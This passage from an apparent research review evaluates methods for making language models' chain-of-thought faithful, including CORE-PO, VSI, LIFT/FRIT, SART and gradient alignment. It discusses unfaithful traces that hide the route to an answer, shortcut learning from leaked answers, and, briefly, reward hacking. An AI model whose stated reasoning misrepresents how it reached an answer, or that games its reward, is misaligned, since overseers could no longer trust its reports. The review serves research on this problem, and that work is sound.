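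CORE-PO samples five responses to a question and asks the model whether the reasoning in each is correct. The probability that the model assigns to "true" is its confidence in the reasoning. The method measures confidence in the answer the same way, given the reasoning, and multiplies the two numbers to score the response. A response with confidences of 0.9 in its reasoning and 0.8 in its answer scores 0.72, while one with 0.6 and 0.95 scores 0.57. The model is then trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes the higher-scoring response more probable relative to the lower-scoring one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference.

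CORE-PO's gains over majority-vote training were clearest on multiple-choice questions, where a bad argument can most easily end in the right answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 30.6% to 34.3% with voting and to 37.5% with CORE-PO. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions with open answers, both methods reached 49.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, CORE-PO beat voting by 1.8 points on GPQA but trailed it by 0.5 on MATH.

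Jang and colleagues also ran an experiment with an answer key, which gives direct evidence on whether selecting examples with correct answers also selects good reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had OpenAI's o4-mini judge the reasoning.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| Reward for correct answers | 87.4% | 73.6% |
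| Reward for correct answers and confident reasoning | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Rewarding only correct answers improved the answers but made the reasoning worse. Jang and colleagues traced the decline to the model discussing every option. When asked at what temperature water freezes, the model correctly chose 0°C but then described 32 as the boiling point in Fahrenheit. With the confidence reward, it gave the freezing point and stopped. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing fewer statements that could be wrong. The errors about rejected options may also have had no influence on the answer. If so, removing them makes the trace sounder but not more faithful.

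When a model is trained on its own grades, its confidence can rise more than the quality of its reasoning. After training without an answer key, the model's average confidence on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of its reasoning that o4-mini accepted rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. The gap between the two grew from about 5 points to about 13. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could reinforce wrong reasoning, and these figures suggest that the training itself increases overconfidence.

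### Recomputing the steps

In mathematics a program can check some of the steps. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on its own solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K for five rounds. In each round the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. Verified Self-Improvement, or VSI, keeps a solution only if it passes four checks:

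- The final answer is correct.
- At least 80% of the calculations that the program can find, such as "9 × 5 = 45", are right.
- No named quantity changes by more than half between mentions more than two steps apart.
- Counts are whole and not negative, and parts add up to their whole where the program can tell.

In the first round, an answer check alone kept 78% of all solutions and VSI kept 52%, so VSI rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers. Zhang describes these as lucky guesses with flawed reasoning.

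| Rule for keeping solutions | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 45.5% |
| One random solution per problem | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Correct answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Majority answer | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| All four checks | 91.0% | 51.2% |

*Test accuracy after five rounds of training on GSM8K*

Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 86.6% in the third round with answer checking and then fell slightly, but with VSI it was still rising in the fifth. Zhang also trained on pairs in which both answers were correct but only one solution passed the other checks. This raised the final score only slightly, to 91.2%.

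After five rounds, VSI was 5.2 points ahead of answer checking on GSM8K, but the filter may not work for the reason Zhang gives. The checks are looser than "every step" suggests. A solution with five calculations can still pass with one wrong. If the program finds no calculations in a solution, the solution passes the arithmetic check automatically, which happened with about 22% of correct solutions in the first round.

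The filter may also reject sound solutions. A solution that uses "total" first for a number of apples and later for their price could fail the consistency check. A pattern that matches two numbers and a result could find "3 + 2 = 10" inside "5 + 3 + 2 = 10". Zhang audited 100 rejected solutions and estimated a false rejection rate of 2% to 4%, but two other figures suggest it is higher. When Jang and colleagues had o4-mini judge the reasoning of an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, o4-mini accepted it 84.2% of the time, exactly the share of answers that were correct. Right answers with wrong reasoning therefore seem rare on this dataset, at least for that model.

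In Zhang's results, 84.1% of correct solutions passed the arithmetic check, 87.2% the consistency check and 91.8% the constraint check. If failures were independent, 67.3% would pass all three, and the actual figure was 66.3%. Unrelated parsing errors would produce roughly this result, whereas confused reasoning should tend to make a solution fail several checks at once.

If many rejected solutions were sound, the higher accuracy must have another cause, and length is a plausible one. Zhang cut off test answers at 2,048 tokens. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) let a Qwen3-4B-Thinking model write an average of 6,517 tokens and measured 97.8% on MATH-500, where Zhang measured 45.5%. Many of the failures in Zhang's tests were probably unfinished answers. A long solution contains more statements that could fail a check, so VSI may favour short ones and teach the model to finish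 within the limit. Zhang could test this by reporting the length of answers after training and by comparing VSI with a filter that discards a random third of the correct solutions.

Recomputing steps can still catch errors that CoPeD's weight would miss. A calculator that could handle factorials would reject the bookshelf trace, which gives a product as 48 when it is 96. CoPeD's weight would miss this error because the student's loss on "48" would be close to zero right after the trace had stated it.

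### Training on the steps that support each other

The calculator treats each step separately, but some steps in a piece of reasoning support later ones and others don't. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro draw a graph of these dependencies. For each step and for the answer, it listed the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to derive that step or answer from the question. In one trace about a circle, the model rearranges the equation, completes the square, reads off the radius and computes the area. The graph is a chain because each step needs only the one before it. Other language models drew similar graphs from the same traces.

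Liu and colleagues call a trace unfaithful to the extent that the model's predictions depend on steps outside this support. They compute two quantities for each step:

- D₁ is how far the model's predictions move when it loses sight of every earlier step except the supporting ones.
- D₂ is how far they then move when it loses the supporting steps as well.

D₁ and D₂ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, each summed over all the tokens in the trace. Unfaithfulness is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). For the circle, D₁ is 6.5 and D₂ is 133, so unfaithfulness is 4.7%.

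Computing these divergences during training would be expensive, so Liu and colleagues use a cheaper objective. Let p_F be the probability of the trace when the model sees all earlier steps at each point, and p_H its probability when the model sees only the supporting ones. After ordinary rejection sampling, they maximise

(1 − α) log p_F + α log p_H = log p_F − α (log p_F − log p_H)

The left side trains the model on each trace twice, once with the full history and once with the unneeded steps hidden. This should help because the right side is the usual objective minus a penalty for how much better the model predicts the trace with the unneeded steps than without them. The average of that difference over the model's own traces is D₁. A joint version first deletes steps that lead nowhere and then applies the same objective.

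| Training of Qwen3-4B | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26 ± 0.59 | 22.05 ± 0.66 |
| Standard rejection sampling | 19.77 ± 0.65 | 22.10 ± 0.71 |
| Faithfulness objective | 19.66 ± 0.63 | 21.83 ± 0.61 |
| Joint objective | 18.25 ± 0.61 | 20.85 ± 0.76 |

*Unfaithfulness in percent, with standard errors*

The clearest result on MATH is that standard fine-tuning raised unfaithfulness by 2.5 points, nearly three standard errors of the difference if the two measurements are independent. But standard fine-tuning barely changed unfaithfulness on Omni-MATH-2, and it lowered unfaithfulness from 27.4 to 22.0 when Liu and colleagues trained Ministral-3-3B on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

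The faithfulness objective had no detectable effect. It lowered unfaithfulness on MATH by 0.11 compared with standard fine-tuning, but did not lower it by even one standard error in any other comparison. One likely reason is that α was between 0.0005 and 0.005, so the version with hidden steps made up at most half a percent of the objective. Liu and colleagues call the improvements relatively modest.

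The joint objective did better, reducing unfaithfulness on MATH by 1.5 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. At a lower learning rate, unfaithfulness was between 16.9 and 17.3, about the same as before fine-tuning, compared with 18.8 after standard fine-tuning. At a higher rate, the advantage disappeared. On this evidence, the joint objective may prevent some of the harm from fine-tuning, but it does not make the model more faithful than it was before. Deleting steps may account for most of the benefit, but Liu and colleagues report no unfaithfulness score for Qwen3-4B trained on shortened traces alone. For a larger Qwen model, shortening alone made no difference (19.38 against 19.35). None of these changes reduced accuracy, which was 78.2% on MATH after standard fine-tuning and 78.8% with the joint objective.

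A lower score would also be weak evidence about shortcuts in the prompt. Every comparison includes the question, so any direct effect of a leaked answer on the model's answer adds nothing to D₁ or D₂. In one test, Liu and colleagues privately told a model that an expert endorsed its earlier answer, and instructed it not to mention this. On MATH, unfaithfulness over the whole trace only fell from 17.7% to 17.2%. A separate score for the answer alone rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, but the training results use the whole-trace score.

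### What a filter can throw away

Filtering out traces with bad reasoning has drawbacks. It also changes the mix of problems and the style of the remaining traces, and some of the traces it removes may be useful.

Fan and colleagues argue that even traces with wrong answers can teach a model to reason. Their method trains a reasoning model to write less when a problem is easy. They collected 1,000 of the model's own traces on hard problems and tested how much of each trace a weaker model needed to reach the right answer. They then cut the trace to that length, or kept it whole if no shorter part was enough. Training on only the 421 traces with correct answers, instead of all 1,000, lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 43.3% on AIME25 and from 53.3% to 33.3% on HMMT25, both mathematics competitions. Fan and colleagues suggest that the filter removed long, exploratory attempts at the hardest problems,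 and trace lengths did vary much less in the filtered set.

This evidence is thin because each competition has only 30 problems, so the differences amount to two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25. The filtered set was also less than half the size of the unfiltered one, and a random sample of 421 traces would have been a fairer comparison. The HMMT25 difference may be luck. In the main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model and method without the filter scored 32.7% on HMMT25, slightly below the filtered version's 33.3%. On AIME25, the model scored 73.3% before fine-tuning, so training made it worse with or without the filter.

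Another problem is that, in Fan and colleagues' formula, every training response ends with the known correct answer. If their code follows this formula, a trace that originally led to a wrong answer is now paired with the right one. Wang, Alazali and Zhong found that small transformers learned to ignore their reasoning steps when this pairing was common enough in training.

A filter can also edit traces without discarding any. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher each patient's case and the correct diagnosis, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on the teacher's traces. The traces often contained phrases such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The student learned to write such phrases even though it was not given the diagnosis. It did so in 33.9% of test cases, and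 named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those.

Singh and colleagues then deleted these phrases from the traces and trained a second student on all 18,388 cases. Accuracy rose from 17.2% to 19.6%. But self-corrections fell from 0.83 to 0.15 per response, below the teacher's 0.28, and expressions of uncertainty fell from 4.53 to 2.12, below the teacher's 4.09.

Singh and colleagues attribute the drop in self-corrections to the deleted phrases, which may have prompted the first student to argue with the ground truth it had invented. If so, most of the lost self-corrections were responses to a problem that the filter had removed. This would not explain why the second student doubted itself less than its teacher, which almost never invented a diagnosis. The deletions did not lower accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide to reasoning on this task, since a simple word-matching program scored 39.4%,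 twice the better student's score. The second student's traces showed fewer signs of doubt, even though it was still wrong four times out of five.

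## Can examples be weighted by how much the answer depends on each reasoning step?

A reasoning trace can support its answer without having helped produce it. One way to check is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. LIFT uses the result of this test to choose and weight training examples. It revises a method that Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025) first published as *FRIT*, which used the same test but a different kind of training.

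### Scoring a step by replacing it

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, 4 of the pens are broken, and the question is how many work. A model writes "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 4 = 32", then answers 32. LIFT tests each step in turn:

1. Search a collection of about 350,000 facts for one from the same domain as the step. Most come from Wikidata, a public database, and the rest are simple sums.
2. Have the model rewrite the fact in the style of the step, and put it in the step's place.
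3. Delete everything after it and let the model continue to an answer.
4. Measure how far the log-probability of the original answer has fallen.

The score of step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁, r̃ᵢ, c)

where q is the question, r₁ … rₙ are the original steps, r̃ᵢ is the replacement, c is the new continuation and a is the original answer. If the replacement lowers the probability of "32" from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = ln 3 = 1.10. If the model works out the 36 again and still gives "32" a probability of 0.85, the score is 0.06.

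Swaroop and colleagues discard continuations that score below 0.5 or above 8, and scale the remaining scores to weights between 0.05 and 1. They don't say how. If the scaling is linear, then

w = 0.05 + 0.95 · (s − 0.5) / 7.5

and a score of 1.10 gives a weight of about 0.13. A weight of 0.5 would take a score of about 4, which means a fall from 0.9 to 0.016.

Each surviving continuation becomes a training example, and the loss counts only the answer and the reasoning after the replacement. An extra term penalises the model for drifting from the base model's predictions. Since w cancels out of the published loss, the 0.13 would matter only through the threshold for appending the correct answer, and the researchers don't state that threshold.

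The scores take a lot of compute, because a trace with ten steps needs ten new continuations. For the larger models, generating 1,000 training examples took about 24 hours on one GPU, and fine-tuning on them took ten minutes.

It is also unclear whether the replacement step removes information or introduces an error, and LIFT scores both cases the same way. LIFT prompts the model to contradict the original step, but the prompt's worked examples often just restate a true fact, turning "Nine minus four equals five" into "9 − 4 = 5". Replacing "3 × 12 = 36" with "9 − 4 = 5" only removes information, and a competent model can work out the 36 again, whereas replacing it with "3 × 12 = 40" gives the model a wrong number to build on.

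### What the experiments found

Swaroop and colleagues evaluate models with this score and two variants. The static measure replaces a step but keeps all the later ones. In the pens example, the second step would still read "36 − 4 = 32", so the answer would hardly change, whatever replaced the first step. The truncation measure removes a step and everything after it, and the model has to answer immediately. It is the only one of the three that involves no planted fact.

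They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested them on three benchmarks, including GSM8K and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. They report that all three measures improved, which they take as some evidence that the models' reasoning really changed. On StrategyQA, for example, Mistral's main score rose from 0.07 to 0.72.

A score of 0.07 corresponds to a 7% fall in the answer's probability, and 0.72 to a fall of about half. The larger score looks like a large effect, since going from certainty to 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.69. However, 0.72 is an average, and a few extreme cases could produce it. If one replacement in eleven scored 8 and the others scored 0, the mean would be 0.73.

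The results compare LIFT with a model fine-tuned on answers alone, although the text calls it the base model. Answer-only training rewards going straight from the question to the answer, and Lobo and colleagues found that it often made Llama's answers depend less on its reasoning steps. Part of the gap between LIFT and this baseline may therefore come from answer-only training weakening that dependence, not from LIFT strengthening it. This could affect the truncation measure most, because a model trained to answer directly has the least need for its later steps.

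Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.41 with LIFT and 0.50 for the baseline. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but they tested 300 to 480 questions per benchmark, so the 0.09 gap is 2.2 to 2.8 standard errors if the two results are independent. The comparison doesn't show whether LIFT lowered Mistral's accuracy or the answer-only training had raised it.

In the ablation that removed the loss on the answer, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K reached 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 0.39. With the answer weighted the same as the reasoning, the score was 1.33 and the accuracy 0.87. (The paper's text gives these two figures for an answer weight of 0.5, but the table lists them under 1.0.) The higher score did not mean the model had become a better reasoner, since it failed about three in five grade-school problems.

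A high LIFT score may partly reflect how often the model's answer changes when it regenerates a trace. LIFT compares the answer's log-probability after a finished trace, which has usually just stated the answer, with its log-probability after a fresh continuation from the replaced step. Some fresh continuations would reach a different answer even if the step were left unchanged. If 40% did so and scored 8 each, and the rest scored 0, the average would be 3.2 even if no step mattered. One control would be to regenerate the trace after the original step too, and subtract that fall in log-probability from the fall after the replaced step. Swaroop and colleagues did not run this control.

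Another experiment gives some reason to worry about instability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to prefer traces that scored well on a test closely related to LIFT's. Their test adds a mistake to one step, regenerates the rest, and measures the average fall in the answer's probability. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.097 to 0.191, but the fall after truncation barely changed, going from 0.121 to 0.119. Answers also became more sensitive to harmless rewording of the trace in 8 of 12 cases across models, datasets and training methods. Sun and colleagues suggest that training a model to react to changes can harm its ability to ignore changes that don't matter.

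### Does LIFT teach models to be misled?

Suppose "3 × 12 = 40" replaces the first step of the pens problem. The model might continue in one of these ways:

| Continuation | Answer | LIFT's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "40 − 4 = 36" | 36 | High score, likely kept |
| "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, and 36 − 4 = 32" | 32 | Score near zero, discarded |
| "36 − 4 = 32" | 32 | Score near zero, discarded |

The last continuation ignores the false step without comment, which is the behaviour LIFT is meant to reduce. But the filter also discards the continuation that catches the error, arguably the best reasoning of the three, so the model is trained on the one that relies on the error.

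If the misled continuation has a weight above the threshold, the training example contains the reasoning 40 − 4 = 36 but gives the correct answer, 32. The loss on the reasoning then trains the model to build on a false step, while the loss on the answer trains it to ignore the result of that reasoning. Wang, Alazali and Zhong found that small transformers learned to skip their steps when wrong steps came with right answers often enough. The ablation is consistent with this, since removing the loss on the answer more than doubled the score and more than halved the accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy may have a simpler cause, such as responses that no longer ended in a readable answer.

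Other methods teach the model to use misled reasoning without teaching it to write such reasoning. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also trains on examples whose reasoning leads to a wrong answer, but it applies the loss only to the answer, and the target is the answer that the reasoning supports. *SCOTT* (2023) used the same idea earlier, with a keyword to mark which kind of example the model was seeing.

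These methods still train a model to follow faulty reasoning when it meets some. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, treat this as the goal. During training, their method changes an operator in the model's trace, for instance from minus to plus, and lowers the loss when the answer distribution moves:

L = L_task − λ · KL( p(y | x, z) ‖ p(y | x, z′) )

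Here x is the question, z is the original trace and z′ is the altered one. Among the GSM8K questions answered correctly, such a change altered the answer on 22.4% with standard fine-tuning and 85.1% with the new training. In one example, the original answer is 12 and the altered trace reads "20 + 8 = 12". A standard model still answers 12, while the trained model answers 28. Akter and colleagues count this as proof that the trained model depends on its trace.

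Accuracy hardly changed, at 80.5% compared with 81.3%. The task loss rewards correct answers after intact traces, so a model can do well on ordinary questions and still follow any error in its trace. Testing accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore miss most of the harm.

### What a low score can hide

How often the filter discards good reasoning depends on how often models correct planted errors. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran nearly the same test on Gemma-2-9B, using questions the model had answered correctly. They altered a reasoning step, deleted the steps after it, let the model continue, and had another model sort the continuations.

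| Questions | Accuracy before the test | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, a low score nearly always meant that Gemma had ignored the error, as LIFT assumes. But on MMLU, nearly half of the continuations that kept the right answer had openly corrected the error. Ignored and corrected errors are hard to tell apart automatically. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge's instructions, the share of these continuations classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people labelling a sample of 500 agreed on 97.4% of them, so the distinction is real.

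The last column suggests another problem for LIFT. Gemma followed errors more often on tasks it found harder, and Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their model explains to task difficulty. On MMLU, Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of high-school psychology cases and 53.7% of global facts cases. A model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for rejecting a confident false claim. Keeping only high-scoring continuations may therefore select for questions the model is unsure about more than for faithful reasoning.

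Jia and Mu attribute only 0.8% of the variation to the kind of alteration, but their results suggest that the kind matters on hard arithmetic. Verbal alterations, such as a confident false claim, misled Gemma about a fifth of the time on the calculation tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Changed numbers and operators misled it 64.5% of the time on one of those tasks, multistep arithmetic. LIFT mixes irrelevant facts with contradictions, so it could give quite different scores to steps that matter equally.

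Models trained to reason at length correct errors more readily. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) changed a digit in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on three-digit addition problems and let the model continue. Of 60 continuations that they labelled by hand, the model openly corrected the error in 44 and followed it to a wrong answer in 2. In another 8 it reasoned from the wrong number but gave the right answer, and in 6 it inserted an unnecessary step that brought the sum back to the correct value. Kang and colleagues regard both correcting and following the error as signs that the model uses its reasoning. A test based on changed answers would detect only the 2 cases in which the model followed the error.

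Kang and colleagues also found that planting an error can change how the model computes. When they altered one intermediate sum, the next step followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier text. When they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on unaltered problems, the rate rose to 73.3%. Apparently the model usually relies on that sum but draws on other information when the sum has been altered. A step can therefore score low on LIFT's test even if the model relied on it in the original trace.

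This recovery is common in other reasoning models. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine of them on problems they had all solved. The interventions included replacing a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph and inserting a false mathematical fact, both close to what LIFT does. In most conditions, the majority of continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of a trace. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped the models recover. If LIFT were applied to such models, its filter would mostly keep the continuations that failed to recover, which would probably contain fewer of these expressions.

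Models can recover from an error without visibly correcting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left a planted error uncorrected but still answered correctly in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K problems, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. LIFT's concern is justified for these models, because a reader of the trace would expect a wrong answer. A better filter would treat open corrections as good examples and give low weights only to silent ones.

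### How the first version differed

FRIT, which did not train on misled reasoning, checked whether replacing a step changed the answer but did not measure by how much. The researchers kept the step if the answer changed. Otherwise, they deleted it and everything after it, and had the model write a new ending that reached the same answer. They repeated this along the trace until every remaining step had passed the test.

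The result was the preferred trace in a pair. The rejected trace was the original with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact, and both ended in the same answer. Swaroop and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, in three rounds of 480 questions. They made new pairs for each round because training may change which steps the model's answer depends on. They presented the method as more scalable than FRODO, an earlier approach from *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) that also trains on altered reasoning.

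| Benchmark | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.2 ± 0.8 | 66.6 ± 0.3 | 32.9 ± 2.6 | 33.6 ± 5.0 |
| SVAMP | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 1.2 | 26.9 ± 3.1 | 27.3 ± 3.2 |
| StrategyQA | 83.9 ± 0.7 | 84.7 ± 0.9 | 39.6 ± 4.6 | 41.1 ± 2.4 |

*Percentage of steps whose replacement changed the answer, with standard errors. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems.*

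Only Mistral's improvement on GSM8K is clearly larger than chance, at about four standard errors, while the others are all below one. A model can also succeed on the pairs just by spotting the irrelevant sentence in the rejected trace. Learning to avoid such sentences could improve the reasoning without making the answer depend more on it. That might explain why accuracy rose more than faithfulness, with Mistral going from 35.0% to 42.6% on GSM8K and Qwen from 91.4% to 96.0%.

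Mistral's high faithfulness scores on StrategyQA are doubtful for another reason. Before training, it answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, while guessing yes or no should get about half right. Many responses probably contained no answer that the program could recognise. FRIT counts a step as important whenever a second program fails to match the new answer to the old one, so unrecognised answers would raise the score. Weaker models also change their answers more between samples, which may be why Mistral looks more faithful than Qwen on every benchmark.

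LIFT removed the need for pairs and replaced the yes-or-no test with a graded score. But FRIT's preferred traces at least contained no planted facts and ended in the model's original answer. Neither version rewards the model for catching an error.

### Testing whether trained models recover from errors

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether LIFT-trained models recover from errors. Sun and colleagues describe FRIT but don't include it in their experiments. Research on related training suggests the result is hard to predict.

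In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the researchers tried to teach models the opposite habit, correcting their own errors. They planted an error in a worked solution, followed it with "I made a mistake" and the correct step, and left the error out of the loss, as LIFT does with its replaced step. The models did not learn to correct themselves, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the planted errors and the models' own. The same mismatch might limit the harm from LIFT, because a model that has learned to build on a stray fact about geography won't necessarily build on its own mistake in long multiplication.

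Any harm may also be reversible. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning restored reasoning in models fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions in which a planted error carries through to a wrong final answer. If a developer used LIFT before reinforcement learning, the later training might therefore remove the bad habit, but it might also remove the answer's added dependence on the reasoning steps.

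*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) offers a suitable test. It trains models to continue from the beginnings of failed solutions so that they get better at recovering from early mistakes. The researchers take a model's own wrong solution to a competition problem, keep the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and generate 32 continuations from each point. They measure recovery as the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

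Running this test on Mistral before and after LIFT, and on the model fine-tuned on answers alone, would distinguish between the two explanations for the higher score after LIFT. If LIFT made the model use its reasoning more without making it more likely to follow wrong steps, the recovery rate should not fall. If the rate does fall, the model depends more on its steps partly because it has become less able to correct errors in them.

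## Can gradients show which examples teach a shortcut?

Comparing gradients can show whether learning from a new example would help the model on a set of trusted examples, where the shortcut doesn't work. It doesn't necessarily show how the model uses its reasoning now, which an intervention test measures.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example and v the gradient of the average loss on the trusted set. A training step on the example with a small learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg, which changes the trusted loss by about −η g·v. The step therefore lowers the trusted loss when the dot product is positive and raises it when negative. Most methods use the cosine, g·v / (‖g‖ ‖v‖), which runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the sizes of the gradients.

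In the toy model, one parameter controls reliance on a leaked ID and the other controls reliance on worked steps. The example with only a leak pushes the parameters along (0.5, 0), the example with a leak and sound steps along (0.5, 0.5), and the example with only sound steps along (0, 0.5). Trusted problems without a leak also push along (0, 0.5), so the three examples' cosines with the trusted set are 0, 0.71 and 1. The leak-only example therefore looks useless but not harmful. Its cosine would be negative only if the trusted set included problems with a wrong number in the ID. If the trusted problems also contained the leak and pushed along (0.5, 0.5), the cosines would be 0.71, 1 and 0.71, and the leak-only example would look as good as the one with only sound steps.

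### Weighting by alignment

SART (Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training), the method from Cao and colleagues, combines two signals. The alignment A is the cosine above. The answer share R is the fraction of the gradient that comes from answer tokens:

R = Σ_answer ‖∇ℓₜ‖ / Σ_all ‖∇ℓₜ‖

The lower sum covers the reasoning and the answer. With the paper's settings, the shortcut score behind the weight w = exp(−3S) is

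S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.8 gets S = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and a weight of exp(−2.1) = 0.12. If an example's gradient is unrelated to the trusted one (A = 0) and R is below 0.5, it gets S = 0.3 and a weight of 0.41, so it still loses more than half its weight.

The idea behind R is that a gradient concentrated on the answer teaches the model what to answer instead of how to work it out. This makes sense for very short traces. But with 200 tokens of reasoning and a one-token answer, R can exceed 0.5 only if the answer's gradient is larger than those of the 200 reasoning tokens combined, which is unlikely because the trace has usually just stated the answer. For the bookshelf trace, R would be close to zero even though the answer came from the leaked ID.

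### A projection that ignores the sign

SART also changes the direction of some gradients. If A is below 0.3, it subtracts the component of the example's gradient that lies along the trusted gradient:

g′ = g − γ (g·v / ‖v‖²) v

The main experiments use γ = 1, which removes the component entirely. Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and two examples have gradients (−1, 4) and (1, 4). Their cosines are −0.24 and 0.24, so the rule applies to both, and both become (0, 4). A step on (−1, 4) would have raised the trusted loss and a step on (1, 4) would have lowered it, so the projection removes a harmful component from the first gradient and a helpful one from the second.

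Cao and colleagues describe the removed component as non-transferable, but they define v as the gradient that improves general reasoning. The rule would probably affect most examples, since the average alignment they report for ordinary fine-tuning is −0.08. After the projection, a step on an affected example has no first-order effect on the trusted loss, which makes SART's large gains hard to explain. The code may do something different, such as projecting only when the cosine is negative, which is the usual rule in multi-task learning, where the technique comes from. The results may also depend on a more elaborate version described in the paper, which searches for the most harmful direction.

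*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse and keeps only the trusted part of a gradient. The researchers fine-tune a model briefly on clean data, find the main directions in which the weights moved, and restrict later reinforcement learning to those directions. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems with leaked answers. After two passes over the data, the model's reward on problems without a leak was 0.00 with ordinary reinforcement learning and between 0.51 and 0.53 with the restriction. This is a preliminary study of one model and one kind of leak, and the researchers note that a tight restriction also limits useful learning. Their rule doesn't check the sign either, so in the two-dimensional example it would turn (−1, 4) into (−1, 0), which keeps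 the harmful component.

### What SART's experiments found

Cao and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.2 million parameters on three synthetic tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model decides whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. The other tasks imitate financial compliance and causal reasoning. They measured robustness as accuracy on problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

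| Training | Accuracy | Robustness | Detection of shortcut examples (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 19.4% | – |
| Just Train Twice | 67.9% | 19.0% | – |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% | – |
| Discarding examples the model is confident about | 74.7% | 54.6% | 0.69 |
| SART, weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% | 0.85 |
| SART, projection only | 73.5% | 40.5% | 0.82 |
| SART, both | 92.5% | 87.9% | 0.64 |

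*Averages over three tasks*

The full SART method performs far better than the other methods. Its weights alone gave about the same accuracy as discarding confident examples, which needs no trusted set, and were 14.5 points less robust. Most of SART's advantage therefore depends on the projection, whose formula is doubtful.

The detection scores make the gains harder to explain. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are shortcuts) with recall (the share of shortcuts that the method flags). Because 70% of the training examples follow the shortcut rule, flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.82. Only the weights-only version scores higher, and the version with the best accuracy has the worst detection. In a search over 80 combinations of settings, the best result was 87.6% accuracy and 74.2% robustness. Puzzlingly, the main experiment used the same settings as that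 result but reached 92.5% and 87.9%.

The tasks also suit the method unusually well. If the shortcut rule sets the labels for 70% of the examples, some training examples will wrongly label 7 + 1 as at least 10. A trusted set can expose wrong labels like this more easily than it can expose a trace that reaches the right answer by luck. The trusted set is also large, with 500 examples that all follow the true rule, while only about 600 of the 2,000 training examples do. Cao and colleagues don't report results for a model trained directly on the trusted examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires SART. The results also provide little evidence about traces, because the paper's separate reasoning score for arithmetic equals accuracy to the decimal for every method in the breakdown by task.

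### Alignment in larger models

In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested gradient alignment on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, computing each problem's gradient from several sampled answers. In each round, they trained only on the problems whose gradients had the highest cosine similarity to the trusted set's gradient.

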